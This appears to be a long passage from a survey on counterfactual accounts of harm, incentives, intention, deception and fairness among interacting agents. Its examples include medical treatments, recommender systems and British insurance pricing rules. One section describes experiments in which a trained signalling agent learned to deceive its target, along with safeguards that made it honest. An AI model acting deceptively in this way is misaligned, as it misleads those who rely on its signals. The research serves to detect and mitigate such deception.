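For the sepsis simulator, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the sum differed from the agents' total by as much as 95 per cent, whereas the Shapley shares always add up to that total. As before, the clinician's share fell as trust increased and reached zero at full trust, while the AI's share grew. In a smaller set of 437 actions, a few moments usually accounted for most of the environment's part of the effect.

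Again, the number of groups to check doubles with each additional agent, though sampling can give approximate shares with far fewer calculations. Each calculation also requires simulating many alternative episodes and working out what every agent would do in each new situation. In the gridworld, the language model took more than 90 per cent of each episode's simulation time.

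## Can counterfactuals reveal harm, deception or unsafe incentives?

The measures of responsibility in the previous section start from an outcome that everyone agrees was bad. Safety researchers often first need to answer questions such as whether an action hurt anyone, or whether an agent stands to gain by misleading people. Harm, deception and incentives also have counterfactual definitions, but most were designed for a single agent in an environment with no other strategic agents.

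### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80 per cent survive. Richens, Beard and Thompson argue in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that doctors would still prefer treatment 1, because nobody who dies after receiving it would have lived without it.

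Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which here is no treatment. If *y* is the actual outcome and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person affected, the harm is

Σ P(*y′* under the default | what happened) × max(0, *U*(*y′*) − *U*(*y*))

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y′* that the default could have led to. Because of the maximum, an imagined outcome counts only if the person would have been better off in it. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the harm to expect before acting.

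Suppose 100 patients receive treatment 2 and the allergy is unrelated to the course of the disease. Of the 50 who would have recovered untreated, 10 are allergic and die. Of the 50 who would have died untreated, 40 survive. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0.1 and the expected benefit is 0.4. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. For both treatments, the benefit minus the harm is 0.3, the rise in the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8.

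Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to do any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. They propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility. With a multiple of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Penalising risk does not have the same effect as penalising harm. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and refund the investor's $80. An assistant penalised for variance never adds the $10, because doing so leaves the variance unchanged, and some such assistants cancel a profitable investment. An assistant penalised for harm adds the $10 if its penalty multiple is above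 about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

### Why outcomes alone are not enough

The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the allergy being unrelated to the disease. The harm is 0 if only patients who would have died anyway are allergic, and 0.2 if only those who would have recovered anyway are allergic. A trial would produce the same records in all three cases.

Suppose a treatment 3 also saves 80 per cent of patients and has a harm of 0.1. An objective based only on actions and actual outcomes gives treatment 2 the same score whichever patients are allergic. Whichever of the two treatments it scores higher, there is a population in which that treatment does more harm than the other without saving more patients. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any such objective, including rewards learned from human feedback, provided the user cares enough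 about outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the default. Retraining the agent in the new population doesn't help if its objective stays the same.

The theorem shows that a bad population exists, but not that an agent is likely to meet it. The comparison also favours the harm-averse agent, which avoids the mistake because it knows the structural equations of the new population. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm when the equations are unknown. But the bound calculated from survival rates alone is 0.2 for both treatment 1 and treatment 2. Doctors can tell the two apart because they know how each treatment works.

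Counterfactual analysis can make a large difference when the analyst has a usable model. Richens and colleagues took a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to randomised trials, and measured harm against a dose of zero. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the effect by only 2 per cent. The model keeps each patient's random factors the same across doses, an assumption about noise that trials cannot check.

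### When somebody else would have done it

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. If we imagine Alice leaving the clubs alone and let Eve follow her rule, Bob loses them anyway, so Alice has done him no harm. To avoid this conclusion, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's action fixed. Eve did not steal the clubs in the actual case, so she does not steal them in the imagined one, and Alice's theft costs Bob their full value. The same choice arises in the pricing example, where we can hold fixed either a rival's price or its pricing rule.

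Holding the other agent's action fixed isn't always right. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with identical equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach Eve, shoots Bob to spare him the torture. They hold Eve's action fixed in the first case and find that Alice harmed Bob. In the second, they let Eve's action change in response to Alice's, because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture, and they find no harm. Whether an action counts as harmful therefore depends on the default action and the causal paths included, and someone has to choose both.

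Neither option lets Eve choose a new rule, but in the home-insurance model, the insurers' new pricing rules turned the expected gain for customers into a loss. The harm can also take several values when the changed game has several equilibria.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if their utility ends up below the default and taking that action rather than some alternative was an actual cause of their getting this outcome rather than a better one. "Actual cause" has the Halpern-Pearl meaning from the previous section, so the analyst may hold some other variables at their actual values.

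In their example, an automated car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, may need ten to take control. The car steers into a fence, and Bob is injured. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 for a collision and 1 for no injury. If we hold fixed that no collision took place, Bob would have been unhurt without the fence, so steering into it harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reserve the term "strict harm" for cases where the alternative would not have turned out worse. Driving on would have led to the collision, so steering into the fence was not strictly harmful compared with driving on. Bob claims he could have avoided both the fence and the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him was an option, the car strictly harmed him.

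They have two main objections to the definition of Richens and colleagues. The first is that the default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare reaction that is worse than the disease. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the natural one here is no treatment. The second objection is that the modeller can tailor the verdict by choosing which causal paths to include. Richens and colleagues reply that studies of treatment effects also leave the choice of comparison and paths to the analyst.

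They offer a counterexample in return. A soldier is drowning while an officer watches from the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction was an actual cause of the death. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

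The counterexample works because the definition permits holding the first sniper's action fixed, even though he would have reacted to a rescue. Richens and colleagues face the same choice when they decide whether to fix Eve's action. Neither side has a general rule for this choice, so anyone who reports harm among several agents should say which reactions the calculation allowed.

The choice is easier when only one person reacts. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that give an expert a short list of possible answers. The system causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. The paper's method looks for settings that keep average harm below a limit the user chooses.

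### Reading incentives from a diagram

Harm concerns what an action does to somebody. A designer may also want to know in advance what an agent would gain by doing. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and others, defines two properties of a decision problem:

- There is a response incentive on a variable if an optimal agent has to let its decision depend on that variable.
- There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent's payoff would change were it able to use its decision to influence that variable alone, with the decision's other effects unchanged.

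A control incentive on a variable is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and then to the agent's utility. A response incentive requires a chain from the variable to the decision, and the last arrow must carry information the agent can use.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can illustrate both. The system can show a comedy, a drama or an addictive video, and it earns 1 if the user watches. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, the system knows which, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference. Arrows lead from the system's choice to watching and from watching to the system's payoff, and the system does have a control incentive on watching.

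The diagram also has an arrow from the user's preference to the system's choice, but there is no response incentive, because the addictive video always works and the system can ignore what the user likes. If we take that video out of the catalogue, the system gets 0.5 on average by ignoring the preference and 1 by responding to it, so a response incentive appears. Because the diagram is the same in both cases, we need the numbers to establish that an incentive is present, although the diagram alone can rule one out.

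Designers can remove a system's incentive to control a variable by cutting the causal path that runs from its decisions through that variable to its reward. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a system chooses posts to earn clicks, and the posts can change the user's opinions. If the designer instead rewards the clicks predicted by a user model that the posts cannot influence, the system gains nothing by changing opinions but still has reason to show posts the user would want. The posts may still change opinions as a side effect.

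### When an agent loses by knowing more

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper on the same two incentives, limits its criteria to diagrams with a single decision. A simple example of a sale shows what can go wrong when there are two decision-makers.

A machine is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 12 to the buyer and 8 to the seller, and a bad one is worth 4 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. The price is fixed at 6. The buyer decides whether to make an offer, and the seller then accepts or refuses. The buyer can't inspect the machine.

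| What the seller knows | Buyer offers? | Seller accepts | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the machine | Yes | Always | 2 | 2 |
| Its quality, without the buyer's knowledge | Yes | Only if it is bad | 3 | −1 |
| Its quality, and the buyer knows this | No | Would accept only if it is bad | 0 | 0 |

Knowledge raises the seller's gain from 2 to 3 if it is secret, but lowers it to 0 if the buyer knows about it. As with acting on an inclination, the extra option hurts only because someone else expects it to be used. The seller could ignore the inspection, but the buyer has no reason to expect that.

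The inspection's effect on the buyer also depends on whether it is secret. Under Richens and colleagues' measure, with no inspection as the default, a secret inspection causes the buyer an expected harm of 3, because half the time the buyer misses a gain of 6 on a good machine. An open inspection causes the same expected harm but also brings an expected benefit of 1, because half the time the buyer avoids a loss of 2 on a bad machine.

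The single-agent criteria miss what matters most to the seller. The seller has a response incentive, because once it receives an offer it does better by using what it knows. But the criterion does not show that the seller would pay up to 2 for the buyer to be sure that the seller knew nothing. The control criterion finds no incentive on the buyer's offer, because the buyer moves first and no arrows lead from the seller's decision to the offer. Yet the seller's rule influences the buyer's rule. If the seller could bind itself to accept every offer, the buyer would make one and the seller would recover its gain of 2. An analyst can find this incentive only by including the arrows between strategies that Hammond and colleagues add in a mechanised game.

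### What an agent intends

Incentives describe what would benefit an agent, whatever its actual reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues define intention by asking what would have made another action just as attractive. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would have had no reason to light the fire if the payout had been certain anyway, but he would still have lit it if the loss of the car had been certain. So Bob intended to get the payout but not to destroy the car.

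Formally, suppose an agent follows strategy *π* and could have followed *π̂*. It intends a set of outcomes if

E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π̂*, with those outcomes fixed as *π* would have made them]

and no smaller set of outcomes, or of circumstances in which they are fixed, would be enough. The second condition excludes side effects. The definition also covers an agent with several reasons for acting, none of which would have been enough alone.

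An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility, as with a control incentive. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. If a man is driving to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he did not intend that death. This definition of intention excludes foreseen side effects, such as the loss of Alice's car, even if they are almost certain, so a safety test also needs a measure of harm.

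A trained system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues propose testing its behaviour by guaranteeing the outcome and observing whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their definition if the system adapts optimally to every change and changes its strategy only for a strict gain.

They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it counts as intending to get the coin.

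Ward and colleagues also test GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. From this change, Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get the ambulance called. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

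The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Unlike moving a coin, adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't guarantee an outcome. It also gives the model information about the user, and the model may be responding to that. These examples are individual exchanges, so they illustrate the test but are weak evidence of what language models intend.

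### Deception in a game

Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition covers one decision-maker, but deception needs at least two. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and others had developed for structural causal games. A signaller deceives a target about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
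2. The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the claim.

The definition is a way to infer beliefs from behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would have acted differently after observing that the claim is false.

In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. The target sees this action, but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

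In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then avoids attack because the target acts as if the signaller were strong. If the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would raise its average payoff from 2.9 to 3 by honestly retreating when weak. So the weak signaller intends to prevent the attack, and it deceives the target. The third condition is easily met here, because a signaller that always defends doesn't act on its type and so, by this definition, doesn't believe that it is strong even when it is.

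Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller against a target with a fixed strategy. Without safeguards, the signaller learned to deceive. Training it as if its action could not affect the target's decision made it honest in this game. But in a second game, where the signaller could earn a reward only by informing the target, it learned nothing this way. A second method started from an honest strategy and replaced it only with better ones that passed a check for deception. This method found the best honest strategy in both games.

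Both games are simple enough to solve by hand, and the check covers every possible situation. Because the target's strategy was fixed, the experiments do not show how a target would respond if it knew about the safeguards.

### Ruling out bad equilibria

The same payoffs allow another equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target attacks only if it sees a defence. A strong signaller retreats to avoid attack. The target still mistakes weak signallers for strong ones, but a weak signaller that retreats acts as an honest one would. If we compare its strategy with honesty, it does not cause the mistake intentionally, so it does not deceive.

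Whether this game leads to deception therefore depends on the equilibrium. A designer can't choose the equilibrium directly but may be able to change the rules. The table compares two changes that both sides know about in advance: a fine of 1.5 for any weak signaller that defends, and a rule that reveals the signaller's type to the target.

| Rules | Equilibrium | Signaller's average | Target's average | Deception? |
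|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Always defend | 2.9 | 0.9 | Yes, when weak |
| Original | Always retreat | 2.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Fine | Honest | 2.8 | 1 | No |
| Fine | Always retreat | 2.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Target sees the type | Honest | 2.8 | 1 | No |

The fine removes the deceptive equilibrium, but signallers may still always retreat. Showing the type also removes the target's false belief. The last row assumes subgame perfection, which rules out an empty threat to attack strong signallers that defend. The fine requires somebody to find out afterwards who was weak. Showing the type requires a reliable way to reveal it beforehand.

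A binding public commitment to honesty could work without either, and would give the signaller an average payoff of 2.8. The signaller would gain from committing if it otherwise expected the equilibrium in which everyone retreats, but lose if it expected the one in which everyone defends. It is therefore least likely to commit voluntarily where doing so would prevent deception.

A developer seeking approval usually can't guarantee which equilibrium the agents will reach, so a design should fail if it is unsafe in even one. A critic who claims that the rules make safe behaviour impossible needs to show that the design is unsafe in every equilibrium. The original game fails the developer's test, but it doesn't support the critic's claim, because the equilibrium of always retreating involves no deception.

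The developer's test can reject a sound design because of an equilibrium that real agents would never reach, so its result depends on which equilibria the analyst includes. The equilibrium in which signallers always retreat, for instance, depends on the target attacking anyone who defends. A weak signaller already gets 3 there, the most it can ever get, so only a strong one could gain by defending. A target that reasons this way would not attack a defender, so strong signallers would defend and the equilibrium would break down. If we exclude it for this reason, deception occurs in every remaining equilibrium, and the critic is right about the original rules too.

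## What does fairness require when agents respond to one another?

Fairness, like harm, has a counterfactual definition. A decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had they been of another race or sex. This definition was written for a single decision-maker and a person who doesn't react, so it must be applied carefully when people adapt to decisions about them.

### The same decision in another group

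Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a program that predicts something about a person, such as the risk of an accident. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* the person's other observed features and *Ŷ* the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(*Ŷ* = *y* under *A* ← *a* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = *y* under *A* ← *a′* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

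for every prediction *y*, every alternative value *a′* and every kind of person. Both sides use the person's actual features as evidence about the noise. The right-hand side then changes the attribute and lets everything that depends on it change too.

In one of their examples, an insurer can't observe how aggressively people drive, but aggressive drivers like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, though they drive no worse than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red is *X* = *U* + *A*, where *U* is aggression and *A* is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and accidents cost the insurer £100 × *U*. A member of the group with *X* = 3 has *U* = 2. An insurer that ignores race and charges £100 × *X* treats this driver unfairly, because it charges £300 but would have charged £200 had the driver not belonged to the group. The insurer can avoid this by also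 using race, since it can then calculate *U* = *X* − *A* = 2 and charge £200 in both cases.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Here, the prediction could use aggression but not car colour, which the protected attribute affects. The result also covers cases where the outcome to be predicted is biased. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where police patrol, so an accurate prediction of arrests would reproduce the pattern of policing.

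The formula compares only probabilities, so a lender can satisfy it even if each applicant's decision depends on their sex. For example, a lender could toss a coin for each applicant and approve men on heads and women on tails. Everyone would have a one-half chance of approval, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. A lender that uses only variables unaffected by sex avoids this, because changing an applicant's sex would not change the decision.

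### When the best decision is an unfair one

A lender gains 10 if a borrower repays and loses 30 if the borrower defaults. Employed people repay nine times in ten and unemployed people six times in ten, so the lender earns an average of 6 on a loan to an employed person and loses an average of 6 on a loan to an unemployed person. The lender does best by lending only to employed people, and does not consider race. But some employers are prejudiced, so some qualified applicants who are unemployed would have had a job, and therefore a loan, if they had belonged to another racial group.

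Hammond and colleagues cite a general theorem that, in problems with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a protected attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. A response incentive means that an optimal agent's decision must depend on the attribute, directly or through other variables. The lender has such an incentive, so somebody has to change its payoffs or restrict its choices to make its lending fair. Better data or more careful optimisation won't achieve this.

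Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but the lender may not choose it. For example, if loans to unemployed people broke even on average, lending to everyone and lending only to the employed would both be optimal, but only lending to everyone would be fair.

### Would it still be the same person?

The main objection to the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* concerns its imagined world where "the individual belonged to a different demographic group". *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this assumes the individual's other features stay the same. But race and sex affect where people grow up, how others treat them and what they come to want. Keeping all of that fixed seems to change little more than a label, but if it all changes, it is hard to say in what sense we are still talking about the same person.

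The formal definition is more prone to the second problem, since it keeps fixed only what the attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues recommend that if race is protected and a mother's race influences it, the mother's race should be protected too. This makes the imagined change even larger, because the counterfactual then concerns somebody with a different family history.

We can make the counterfactual well defined by changing only what the decision-maker sees, as researchers do when they send employers identical applications under different names. But this kind of test detects only unfairness that arises at that one step. It would find nothing wrong with the lender above, because the unfairness began with the employers.

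Another reply, which Kusner and colleagues allow for, is to limit the change to particular causal paths. One might count the effect of race on employment as unfair but accept an effect that passes through a free choice of career. This makes the question more precise, but somebody has to judge which paths are acceptable, and people who disagree about discrimination will often disagree about that too.

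One can also treat the counterfactual as a statement about a causal model, with no claim about what a person essentially is. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes the drawback that a predictor is fair relative to a true causal model, which the analyst can only approximate. Nobody is observed in both groups, so several models may fit the data equally well and give different answers about one person, as with the vehicle that yielded by day. I think the first reply is the most secure, and that the others are workable only where people already agree on the model.

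### Fair hiring at unequal cost

With several agents, a decision can pass the test while the people it affects fare very differently. Suppose the firm in the hiring game also sees whether a worker was born in the north or the south. Birthplace has no effect on temperament, the cost of studying or the value of a worker. In one equilibrium, northerners never study and the firm hires them anyway, while southerners always study because the firm would hire a southerner without a degree only half the time.

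Everyone gets a job, and a southerner born in the north would have followed the northern rule, skipped university and still been hired. The hiring decision is therefore counterfactually fair. But northerners have an average payoff of 5 and southerners 3.5, because southerners pay for degrees that give the firm no information. The decision also does not look fair if we change only the birthplace on the application form. Listing a northerner without a degree as a southerner would cut their chance of a job from 1 to one half.

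The theorem about response incentives doesn't reveal the problem either. Given how the workers behave, the firm would do equally well by hiring everyone, so it has no response incentive on birthplace. Its harsher rule for southerners without degrees doesn't lower its payoff, because no such applicant ever appears. But that rule keeps southerners studying. If the firm publicly committed to hiring everyone, southerners would stop studying and gain 1.5 on average, and the firm would lose nothing.

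A law that hides birthplace from the firm would be less reliable. The firm would have to use one rule for both groups, and either existing pattern could spread to both. Southerners gain if nobody studies, but if everybody studies, the groups become equal because northerners drop to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues ask to whom a process is fair, and whether fairness to one agent might have to be traded against fairness to another. Here the answer depends on which equilibrium follows the law.

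A 2023 paper reported no known application of causal definitions of fairness to settings with several agents, although economists had long studied fairness in games. It suggested a lack of suitable models as a possible reason. Later work has extended counterfactual fairness to repeated decisions, to people who react and to populations of agents, but none of the studies below models several agents who take one another into account when choosing strategies.

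### Decisions made week after week

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, study programs that learn from experience which action to take at each step. Their case is PowerED, a trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a program chose between a short automated call, a longer recorded one and 20 minutes with a human counsellor, based partly on the pain patients reported. According to research they cite, Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons. A program that is not given patients' ethnicity could therefore still give Hispanic patients less of the counsellors' time.

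Wang and colleagues' method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of every group, and gives the program the whole list. The list is the same whichever group the patient belongs to, so any policy based on it is counterfactually fair. The method averages the training rewards over the groups in a similar way. They report that it greatly improved fair access to counselling in an analysis of the PowerED data.

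The estimates require an assumption about noise. Wang and colleagues assume that it is added to a patient's expected report. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume a strict form of noise monotonicity, under which a patient keeps the same rank in either group. Suppose pain reports follow a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first group, and an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in the second. A patient in the first group reports 5. Under additive noise, they are one point above average and would have reported 7 in the second group. If they keep their rank, they are one standard deviation above average and would have reported 8. A program that offers a counsellor to patients who report 7.5 or more would offer one for a report of 8 but not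 for a report of 7.

Both papers also hold a patient's past treatment fixed. If an earlier, biased program denied a patient a counsellor in the first week, the test in the second week takes that denial as given.

Neither paper models strategic choice. There is one decision-maker, and patients' reports follow fixed equations. If patients learned that reporting more pain brings a human caller, some might exaggerate, and equations fitted to the old reports would no longer describe the new ones.

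### People who respond to a score

Equal treatment can also have unequal consequences. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie et al., 2024) describes an applicant who can repay a loan but could not have if they belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair lender approves both versions of this person with the same probability. If both are approved, one repays, while the other defaults and ends up with a worse credit score. Zuo and colleagues therefore require that a person's later status, after they respond to the decision, be the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

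In one worked example, a person's status is *Y* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *A*, where *A* is 1 or −1 and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are background factors that the person can improve. The lender's score is *U*₁ + *U*₂, which is counterfactually fair. People respond by raising both factors by 1 to increase their score. Everyone's status rises by 2, so there is still a gap of 2 between a person and the same person imagined with the other value of *A*.

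To close this gap, the lender has to give one group a stronger incentive than the other. If the score for people with *A* = −1 were 2(*U*₁ + *U*₂), they would add 2 to each factor. Their status would then be *U*₁ + *U*₂ + 3, the same as for people with *A* = 1. But the scores would now differ between the two worlds, so making the later outcome fair would make the original score unfair.

Zuo and colleagues state as a theorem that this conflict always arises when a person's status depends on their group and the response depends only on background factors and the score. This is too broad, because the gap also closes under a fair score if status has a ceiling and the response raises everyone to it.

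This work models how people adapt their behaviour when the score changes. With a linear score, their response matches the rational choice of someone whose cost of effort is half the square of each change. But the rule is fixed in advance, and people don't respond to one another. Applicants competing for a limited number of loans would have to consider how hard the others were trying, and the model has no equilibrium that accounts for this.

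### Swapping the attributes of every agent

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closest to a game. They consider roads shared by cars with human drivers and cars driven by AI, which are better at finding routes and coordinating. Having a human driver is the protected attribute, and a city might compensate for the disadvantage with dedicated lanes. They propose three measures:

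- demographic parity, under which agents that differ only in the attribute expect equal rewards;
- conditional statistical parity, which makes the same comparison among agents that share some legitimate factor, such as a range of speeds;
- counterfactual fairness, under which each agent expects the same reward after every agent's attribute has been switched.

The counterfactual measure is seriously flawed because every system passes it. It switches the agents' attributes but keeps each agent's policy, available actions and reward function the same, along with the rules of the environment. None of these takes the attribute as an input, so the switch changes nobody's expected reward. In the traffic example, a car with a human driver becomes an "AI-driven" car that still drives exactly as the human did.

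To repair it, the analyst would have to let the attribute influence how an agent behaves or how the environment treats it, and would also have to decide how many agents to change. Switching one human-driven car to AI shows what that car loses by having a human driver. If the analyst instead swaps the driver type of every car on a road where AI drives nine in ten, humans then drive nine in ten, so the result also includes the effect of different traffic.

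La Malfa and colleagues report no experiments. Their agents also do not choose new policies after the switch, though drivers who knew most other cars were driven by AI might well take different routes.

### A price rule with a counterfactual in it

Since January 2022, British insurers have had to follow a rule very close to counterfactual fairness. When a customer renews a home or motor policy, the insurer may not charge more than it would offer them as a new customer. The attribute being varied is length of custom rather than race or sex, and insurers may still charge renewing customers less. The objection about personal identity has little force here, because an insurer can easily calculate a quote for the same house as if its owner were a new customer.

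Hammond and colleagues examine the proposal behind this rule using the home-insurance model described in the introduction. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to a customer, and the inconvenience of switching is equivalent to a £38 cost. Before the ban, new customers are offered £206 and existing ones pay £244, and customers gain £52 on average.

The low offer costs an insurer nothing at this stage, because its own customers can't take it up. The ban opens the offer to them, so insurers compete less for new customers, which weakens the threat that kept renewal prices down. In the published solution, the larger insurer, with 60 per cent of customers, charges everyone £288 and the smaller charges £250. The average gain falls to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = £23.20 (the paper prints 23.12).

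These prices are not an equilibrium. Suppose that, of 100 customers, 60 are with the larger insurer and 40 with the smaller. If the larger insurer's customers who can switch stay, the smaller insurer earns 40 × 44 = £1,760, but it could earn 40 × 90 = £3,600 by charging £296. If they leave, the larger insurer earns only £1,378 from those who remain, but it could keep all 60 and earn £4,860 by charging £287. No other pair of fixed prices is stable either, so the insurers would have to randomise their prices.

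Customers still lose after this correction, and they lose more. Each insurer can always charge its own customers a high price, so neither will cut its price very far to win the other's. Working through these limits step by step shows that the larger insurer never charges less than £261 and the smaller never less than £249. The larger can therefore always keep its customers at £286 and earn £4,800, and the smaller can keep its own at £295 and earn £3,560. A policy is worth £90 more than it costs to supply, so 100 policies create at most £9,000 to share. After the insurers' profits, customers are left with at most £640, or £6.40 each.

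When Hammond and colleagues also remove the cost of switching for everyone able to switch, their solution, in which both insurers charge £224, is unstable for similar reasons. If the insurers randomise their prices, the average gain is about £61 instead of the published £72, still more than the £52 before the ban. So in the model, equal prices help customers only if switching also becomes easier.

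The ban is a pre-policy intervention because it restricts which pricing rules insurers can choose, and they know this when they choose. The calculation uses no evidence about a particular customer, so it is not a full counterfactual. For that, we would start with a customer who renewed at £244, use the renewal as evidence of whether they ever switch, and work out what they would have paid under the ban.

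### What the regulator found

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Paper 25/2*, assess the real ban for the Financial Conduct Authority. Their data cover 16 home insurers with about 80 per cent of the market, from 2019 to early 2024. The table compares their home insurance findings with the regulator's forecasts and the model's published solution.

| | Forecast | Model, ban alone | Home market |
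|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid by new customers | Higher | £206 to £250 | £177 to £222 |
| Price paid on renewal | Lower | £244 to £250 or £288 | £272 before and after |
| Customers who leave their insurer | Fewer | 36% to 21.6% | 26% to 25% |
| Customers overall | Better off | Worse off | No significant effect on prices found |

(The model's switching rates treat every way of settling customers' indifference as equally likely.)

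New customers lost their cheap offers, as both the regulator and the model had predicted. Renewal prices are harder to interpret because the figures are not adjusted for inflation and insurers' expected cost of claims rose by 49 per cent. A price that stayed flat over that period fell in real terms, which favours the regulator's forecast over the model's.

But the actual reform differed somewhat from the ban in the model. On the same day, the regulator also required insurers to make automatic renewal easier to cancel. In the model, the ban hurts customers on its own but helps them when switching is free, and the actual reform lies somewhere between those two cases. Finding no clear effect on home insurance prices is compatible with the model's results, but it is weak support for a model with two firms and one round of pricing.

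Strategic responses also complicate the evaluation. The rules applied to every insurer at once, so Chan and colleagues had no untouched group for comparison. Instead, they compared policies whose margins, before the ban, had risen steeply the longer a customer stayed against policies whose margins had not. In motor insurance, they estimate that the ban lowered prices by £6.63 per policy, with a range from £0.68 to £12.59. But an insurer that had never penalised loyalty competes with insurers that had. If those rivals withdraw their cheap offers, it can raise its own prices too. The comparison would not detect a £10 rise at every insurer.

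Average price gaps between groups cannot replace the counterfactual test. In home insurance, renewing customers paid £95 more than new ones before the ban and £49 more after it. The regulator investigated individual insurers and mostly accepted that the remaining differences came from different customers and products, or from technical errors. In motor insurance, new customers paid £21 more than existing ones before the ban and £109 more after it. The regulator counts this as a success because new customers are riskier and the old prices did not show this.

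The regulator can't tell who gained or who lost. The winners may be vulnerable people who found it hard to shop around, or wealthy people who never bothered. Those who lost cheap offers may be skilled bargain hunters or people who needed the savings.

Insurers may also adapt to the rule. Chan and colleagues describe how a firm could launch a brand at a low price, raise the price for everyone once the brand has enough customers, and then attract new customers with another brand. Each brand would charge new and renewing customers the same price, but loyal customers would still end up paying more. Chan and colleagues don't establish that firms do this, and rising household costs could also explain why basic policies have multiplied.

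## Can simulated alternatives explain what a group of agents did?

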